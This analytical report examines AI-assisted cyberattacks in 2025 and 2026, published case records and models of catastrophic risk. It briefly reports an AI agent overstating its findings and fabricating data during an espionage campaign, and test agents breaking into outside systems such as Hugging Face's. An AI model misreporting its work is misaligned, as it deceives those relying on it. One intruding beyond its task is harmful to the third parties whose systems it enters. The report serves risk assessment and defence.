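Real intrusions involve customers, payroll and people watching the alerts, whereas a test network has no customers or payroll and often nobody watching. Public information about real intrusions is incomplete because companies and governments choose what to publish. Reports since November 2025 have been fairly consistent. Attackers have used AI for most of the work in some intrusions and completed several stages within hours, but the damage has been of familiar kinds.

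### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded, which would be about one in six if a handful means five.

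The attackers had built software that divided the operation into small tasks, gave them to copies of the model and kept track of the results. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further into it, and the final selection of data to take.

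In Anthropic's examples, finding a weakness and using it to get in took the model one to four hours and its human supervisor two to ten minutes. Extracting and sorting a database took the model two to six hours and the supervisor five to 20 minutes. People contributed only 4 or 5 per cent of the working time in these examples, so waiting for their approval need not have slowed the attack much. The model may still have needed them, because Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on the volume and pattern of requests, which measure how much work the model did and not how much each decision mattered.

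The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That obstacle is probably smaller now. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite the experience of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. In 2025, programs that reward people for reporting flaws received a flood of false reports written by AI. AI-written reports were still common in 2026, but curl was receiving more reports of genuine flaws than before AI. Reporting a flaw is much easier than completing an attack, but the Astra models' results in AISI's tests also suggest that such errors no longer stop the best agents.

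Outside experts doubted Anthropic's account. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, they thought the company had probably exaggerated the model's independence and played down the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

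LeCun's accusation is about motive, but a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. A more serious problem is that outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate, because the company named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own networks. Anthropic did describe the human approvals and the model's errors, so much of the dispute is about whether "largely executed without human intervention" fairly describes an operation in which people approved each major escalation.

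### Attacks in 2026

Other attackers soon began working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals and political activists. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

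Criminals linked to a well-known extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes successful breaches at three of them.

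The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The students were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company. The extortion group was already known for large thefts. The activist is a better example of one person doing what used to take a team, but Anthropic could not measure what that person would have achieved without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which it says are not typical. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers*, about a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, quotes a ransomware group member warning the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

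On 19 November 2026 the European Commission publicly confirmed that attackers had used a publicly available AI tool against it. It had detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of this disruption. Some tools were still offline on the day of the announcement, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

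Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the Commission's staff as a whole, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. The Commission declined to name the attackers or assess the scale of the attack, and the published accounts give no times for the stages of the attack. The breach shows that attackers using AI can disrupt a large public institution, but not whether these attackers achieved their goal.

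Five days later Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. The NCSC thought standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

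The NCSC also found the tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. AISI's ranges had no defenders, so they could not show how easily attacks would be detected. The finding is encouraging for organisations that monitor their networks, but the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence is most likely to miss any agents that are already quiet.

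American agencies describe much the same pattern. In CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency reports "numerous" incidents by November at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that attackers used the same methods against the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported AI-assisted campaigns across several critical sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the term for AI that a presidential order requires the agency to use.)

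The FBI goes further than the NCSC on who benefits. In a 13 November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it warned that one public tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. Both agencies may be right, since a tool can offer a typical attacker nothing new and still help a beginner a great deal. But neither has published how many of the attackers were beginners.

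While developers were testing their AI agents in July 2026, the agents also broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents were not misuse, because nobody was using the agents to cause harm.

### How long the stages took

| Case | Part of the attack | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours for the model, 2–10 minutes for people |
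| 2025 espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours for the model, 5–20 minutes for people |
| Theft from a software company, 2026 (Anthropic) | First access to bulk data theft | "Only hours" |
| Takeover of a company's cloud systems, 2026 (Anthropic) | One stolen credential to full control | About 3 hours |
| Attacks with a public AI tool, 2026 (FBI) | Initial targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |

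These times are short, but ordinary attackers can be just as fast. In the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases, attackers stole data within 72 minutes of entry. The FBI counts from the choice of target, so its figure includes preparation that the usual measures leave out. Even so, the time saved on a single attack may matter less than the number of attacks one person can now supervise. If each takes 20 minutes of human attention, one person could oversee about 24 in an eight-hour day, provided that the software keeps the others running.

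All the times in the table, like the figures for ordinary breaches, come from attacks, or parts of attacks, that worked. None of these sources compares the times with those of the same attackers working without AI.

### More flaws, but few exploited

Martin reported that by late September 2026, the surge in discovered flaws had not led to many more attacks, even though software makers were issuing patches at record rates. This suggests that finding flaws had not been the main constraint on attackers.

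In November the security company VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. A steady share still means many more exploited flaws, because the number of recorded flaws has grown so much. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that month that the 2026 total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. At 1.4 per cent, that means about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 if the same share applied.

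The share also does not measure harm, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one organisation or 10,000. Many of the newest flaws have been public for only a few weeks, so attackers may exploit some of them later. They may already be exploiting others undetected.

The gap between flaws found and flaws exploited suggests that attackers were not short of flaws. The NCSC and CISA both found them using familiar weaknesses, many of which organisations could have fixed long ago. A criminal who can already get into hundreds of badly maintained networks gains little from another thousand ways in, and is more likely to be limited by choosing victims, finding valuable data or getting paid. But a single new flaw may be worth a great deal to an attacker who needs to enter one well-defended organisation.

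### Why the effect has not been larger

**Delay** explains part of the gap. The public tool that the FBI warned about came out in July, attackers were using it by August, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Any assessment of AI's effect made over the summer was probably too early. The rise may still overstate AI's effect on the total number of attacks, because the NCSC's count also grows when criminals start using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

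Defenders face delays too. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can automate more freely because they usually know at once whether something has worked. Defenders who install a faulty patch or block the wrong connection can shut down the system they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each change. Organisations therefore may not have installed the record numbers of patches available, and the flaws may become more useful to attackers before they become less useful.

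**Safeguards** may also have kept attackers from using the most capable models. In the cyber cases that Anthropic reported in September, attackers used only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The attackers Anthropic caught were therefore using weaker models than those that had completed whole attacks in AISI's tests.

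Anthropic's evidence cannot rule out misuse that the company failed to detect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work. Those safeguards also failed to stop many of the attacks it describes, at least at first. The activist ran a month-long campaign using stolen access to AI services. Still, Check Point found that many attackers considered models they ran themselves less capable and harder to operate than commercial ones, which suggests that losing access to commercial models would hinder them somewhat. If safeguards are the main reason for the small effect so far, attacks should increase sharply once open models catch up, which the NCSC expects in 2027.

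**Poor visibility** means the effect could be larger than it looks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat from AI agents. Attackers can divide the work among models from several companies, so no company sees the whole attack. In a case researchers discovered in February 2026, attackers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Governments also release little information. The Commission confirmed its breach only after a press report, four weeks after detecting it. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

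Poor visibility would explain a low count of attacks better than it would explain the absence of a known catastrophe. Spies can steal data for years without anyone noticing, but people would notice a long blackout or dozens of deaths, although they might not learn that AI had played a part.

**Friction** remains plausible, especially at the stages after the break-in. Most of the published cases ended in data theft or extortion, which need fewer stages than physical damage does. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. AI made it easy to repeat the attack across companies, but every attempt to reach the model failed. The espionage campaign also got into only a handful of its 30 targets. Without a record of why the other attempts failed, nobody can tell whether one late stage stopped most of them or they failed at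 many different stages.

Delay probably explains much of the quiet summer, since the attacks followed soon after. The evidence that safeguards contributed is weaker, but it is consistent with attackers using different models from those that succeeded in tests. Neither delay nor safeguards would protect the public for long. Friction might, but these cases don't show its separate effect, because attackers were also learning new tools and mostly lacked the best models.

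### Has any attack met the catastrophic threshold?

No publicly reported AI-assisted attack appears to have met California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. None of the reports above mentions a death or a serious injury. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which the FBI included in its November alert, exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, which is serious for them but far from catastrophic.

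The largest data thefts are harder to judge because the victims have not published their costs. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. A loss of $50 per record on 20 million records would total $1 billion. But Anthropic does not report losses on that scale, and, as with Change Healthcare, much of the cost might not count as property damage.

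The 2025 campaign might have fallen outside California's law even if it had caused $2 billion in damage, because people approved the main escalations.

Large technical failures can also look like attacks. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that officials attributed most of the autumn 2026 outages at Microsoft and several US federal bodies to technical faults. The Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident, but Skinner does not link it to AI.

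The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about the next few years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, nine years out of ten would pass without one. The models that solved AISI's hardest range have also been available for three months at most, and only with safeguards.

The NCSC expects more serious attacks by 2028. In November it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that such attacks could include ransomware that uses AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency also thinks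 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

An attack on critical infrastructure can be anything from a stolen customer list to a national blackout, so predicting one is not the same as predicting a catastrophe. CISA has already dealt with AI-assisted incidents at American infrastructure organisations, and none is known to have caused mass harm.

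## How published risk estimates account for friction

Few AI-assisted attacks are on record, so people have to estimate the risk over the next few years. Some start from a model's test scores and treat a high score as a sign of danger. Others list the steps of an attack, estimate how AI changes each one, and calculate the resulting harm. The second method accounts for friction, but its result depends on the number assigned to each step, and most of those numbers are educated guesses.

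### Test scores as a stand-in for risk

AI companies usually test a model for dangerous skills and add safeguards if it scores above a set level. Murray and colleagues call such tests "an imperfect proxy for the actual quantity of interest, which is risk". They argue that without measuring risk itself, a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. A score for one skill also leaves out how skills combine, who the attacker is and how well the victim defends itself.

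Outsiders can check test scores, whereas nobody can check an estimate of how many criminals will take up AI next year. For this reason Anterola and colleagues, who favour calculating expected harm, still propose using a test result to trigger extra safeguards against cyber risk. A model would need them once it could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, within a fixed budget. Because the model has to finish every step, the rule accounts for the attack's length, but not for defenders.

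The rule has a small flaw. Anterola and colleagues apply it to the lower confidence limit of the success rate so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. But with the statistical method they name, a single success always puts that limit above zero.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find the stages at which AI would save attackers the most. They chose seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from records of major attacks. They compare the set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, because researchers can re-estimate the price of the same attacks whenever AI improves.

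Ten of Google's security experts estimated the working days and money that a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost. Preparing the software for the attack was a bottleneck in nine cases and reconnaissance in seven, and on average the two stages made up about 55 per cent of the cost. Even if AI eliminated the cost of both, an average attack would still cost about 45 per cent as much as before.

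Both stages come before the attacker enters the network, so security firms' timing data mostly leaves them out. The experts may still have underestimated the cost, because they had detailed descriptions of attacks that had already succeeded, while the original attackers also had to pay for ideas that failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, "rather than enabling breakthrough capabilities". That finding is now outdated, but the method is still useful for deciding which stages to test. It cannot produce a risk estimate by itself, because it measures the cost of an attack but not how many more people would attack if that cost halved, or how many of them would succeed.

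### From expert judgement to expected losses

In a December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model starts with estimates, for a world without AI, of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage a successful attack does. Estimators then judge how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The results therefore depend partly on test scores and partly on the estimators' judgment of what those scores mean for a real attack.

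Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. The model had ten uncertain factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a high and low value and a level of confidence. They discussed their reasons and then made all the estimates again. This took so much work that Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models, with copies of an AI model answering as five imaginary specialists.

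A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each of its 100,000 runs picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Together, the runs showed how widely the losses could vary.

In the ransomware model, ten criminal groups without AI each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4 per cent of the time. Each success causes about $0.8 million in losses, for a total of $102 million a year. Based on the simulated experts' answers, the most likely loss with the best AI of October 2025 was $103 million, with a 90 per cent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that could solve every problem in both sets of tests, the most likely loss was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

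The range of estimates is too wide to settle an argument about friction, since it includes both a fall in losses of more than 90 per cent and a seventeenfold rise. AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, but it did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. The results therefore do not clearly support the view that friction mainly determines who can attack.

The estimators also had to judge some stages of an attack from tests that had little to do with those stages. Murray and colleagues had no good test of ransom negotiation, so they used one made up partly of cryptography puzzles. Some of the friction the human experts described would not appear in any technical test. For example, a newcomer to ransomware needs other criminals' trust, and company policy often determines whether a victim pays.

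### Where AI seemed to make attacks harder

Expected losses fell in the other two models, which covered espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and cause "operational friction" instead of helping. A team with reliable methods may well lose time checking a tool's mistakes. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, the operators had to check passwords that did not work.

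Part of the fall was an artefact, however, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates for attacks without AI, and so left out rare, very large losses. Suppose an attack without AI causes a loss of $10 million nine times in ten and $100 million the tenth time, for an average of $19 million. An estimator who expects AI to raise the usual loss to $12 million, but forgets the rare case, will give an average of $12 million. That is more than a third lower, even though the estimator expects AI to make the usual attack worse.

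No human expert made estimates for either model, so the result is weak evidence that AI hinders the most capable attackers. Both models are also more than a year old.

### The sevenfold gap

Anterola and colleagues published their estimate in July 2026. They calculate expected harm for each kind of attack by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

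Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance that a skilled attack on a company network succeeds. They got 0.084 by multiplying the chances of success at seven stages, from entry to final damage, and 0.60 from AISI's tests on The Last Ones, in which the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten. They treat these as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

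Small errors can compound into a gap of that size. The seven stages have an average success rate of about 70 per cent, and an average of 93 per cent would have given a product of 0.60. If an estimator puts every stage 20 per cent too low, the product is about a fifth of the correct value. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so the main danger is guessing too low, or too high, at every stage.

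Correlation between stages could also matter, because attackers who get through one stage tend to be better at the next. Murray and colleagues, who supplied the seven figures, asked for each stage's chance given success at the one before, which should already allow for some of this. Even if the figures did not account for correlation at all, it could not close the gap, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least likely stage, which here has a 50 per cent chance.

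**The difference in scenarios** explains less than one might expect. The figures describe a ransomware attack, while the agent in the cyber range had to take over a network, and the hardest stages are not the same. Anterola and colleagues tried widely different values for the two stages that had held agents up most in the cyber range, but the product of the stage values only moved between about 0.05 and 0.12.

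A better explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. The stage figures describe human criminals without AI, and Murray and colleagues published a second set for criminals with AI. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, so the agent doesn't have to break in. It ends when the agent has full control, before any damage. The table applies these corrections one at a time, using the most likely value for each stage with the best AI of October 2025.

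| Calculation | Chance of success | Range result is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Seven stages, criminals without AI | 8% | 7.2 |
| Seven stages, criminals with AI | 15% | 4.1 |
| Same, without the entry stage | 22% | 2.7 |
| Same, without the entry and damage stages | 27% | 2.3 |
| Agent on The Last Ones | 60% | 1 |

Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound, so the table is only a rough guide. But it suggests that most of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of attack. Chance might explain much of the rest, since the range result comes from only ten runs. Mythos Preview was also a newer and better model than the ones the estimators had in mind.

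The absence of defenders probably matters too. The stage figures allow for antivirus software, some monitoring and backups, whereas nobody was defending the range. Anterola and colleagues mention the fixed entry point and the different scenarios among their limitations, but they do not discuss the lack of defenders. This difference could be the most important for real attacks, because a better model would not necessarily close that part of the gap.

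The lower number leaves out AI and the higher one leaves out the company's defences, so neither is a good estimate for a criminal using AI to attack a defended company.

### What the gap does to the total

Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 60 per cent in their main calculation. They take an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large organisations, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 per cent more with it. If 60 per cent of those 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, losses rise by $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added losses total $67.9 billion a year for a model of Mythos Preview's ability that anyone can use online.

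Replacing 0.60 with 0.084 would lower the total only to about $52 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks that need few steps, which the disputed number does not affect. The total is more sensitive to other assumptions. For example, it would fall to about $31 billion if defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the losses from these simpler attacks.

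The estimate may also be too low because it counts only the extra attempts, not any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of ransomware against large organisations at 50 per cent without AI. If AI raised that to 60 per cent for the existing 50,000 attempts, it would add another $20 billion to the estimate. People who worry most about established attackers would say that this help to existing attacks is the larger part of the problem.

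The total is a poor measure of catastrophic risk in any case. Anterola and colleagues point out that it covers a year of mostly small crimes, while California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. Only two of their ten categories, attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole countries, have an average cost above $1 billion. On their assumptions, AI would add one successful attack in those categories about every 380 years.

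That reassuring figure follows almost entirely from their assumption that Mythos Preview would give the most capable attackers little help. The same table implies about seven successful attacks of this kind a year without AI, which is hard to reconcile with a public record in which NotPetya and Change Healthcare stand out. Anterola and colleagues chose the values so that the ten categories would add up to $500 billion, and they say better data should replace those values. Their model sets out the question for catastrophic attacks but does not yet answer it.

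### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, with casualties instead of dollars, but decline to put numbers in it. There have been almost no sophisticated attempts in modern times, nobody has observed a modern attacker complete every step, and the harm is hypothetical. A wrong estimate could go uncorrected for decades, whereas breach reports may eventually correct a wrong estimate of cyber losses.

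Anterola and colleagues could not find a test that covers the whole chain of steps in an attack, still separates good models from better ones and has outside validation. The closest were Anthropic's trials of written laboratory plans. In these, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and its successor by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may have been noise.

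The decision not to publish a number was right, because uncertainty about each stage compounds over the whole attack. Suppose an attack has five hard stages, and 10 and 30 per cent both seem reasonable guesses for a capable group's chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000 on the lower guess and about one in 400 on the higher, which is 243 times as high.

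The structure of the calculation still supports part of the case for friction, since better planning does little to raise the overall risk while the later stages stay hard. But Anterola and colleagues think laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are already making those stages easier. They describe the reassurance as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

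### Estimates that leave friction out

Estimates that leave out friction make an attack look easier than it is. Counting many stages and guessing too low a chance of success at each makes it look harder. So does treating the stages as unrelated, as the results of the Active Site laboratory trial illustrated. A more detailed model is therefore not necessarily more reliable. If the whole chain has been tested, it is usually better to start from that result and adjust for what the test left out.

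None of the three works leaves friction out entirely, but each omits some of it.

| | Rodriguez and colleagues | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Cost of each stage | Yearly loss from each kind of attack | Extra yearly loss worldwide |
| Separate stages | Yes | Yes | In an illustration, but not in the total |
| Defenders | In some tests | Yes, but they do not adapt to AI | None in the test behind the 0.60 |
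| Limits on access to the model | Not included | Not included | Included, with assumed values |

The $67.9 billion estimate has the most important omission, because its figure for skilled attacks comes from a test on a network without defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the test is "not a direct estimate of operational cybercrime success". Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have "complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities", reasoning that people still find ways around safeguards. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it overstates the risk from any model whose safeguards work.

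The AI companies' own risk levels are the best-known statements about near-term danger, and they vary in how much they account for friction. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", so in principle the company has to consider everything between a model's skill and the damage. OpenAI's High level mentions bottlenecks directly, but neither High nor Critical requires a model to complete an attack. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies.

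These levels trigger precautions and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so it would be unfair to read them as failed forecasts. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Five Eyes agencies' warning is harder to assess because it gives no calculation, so readers cannot tell how much friction it allows for.
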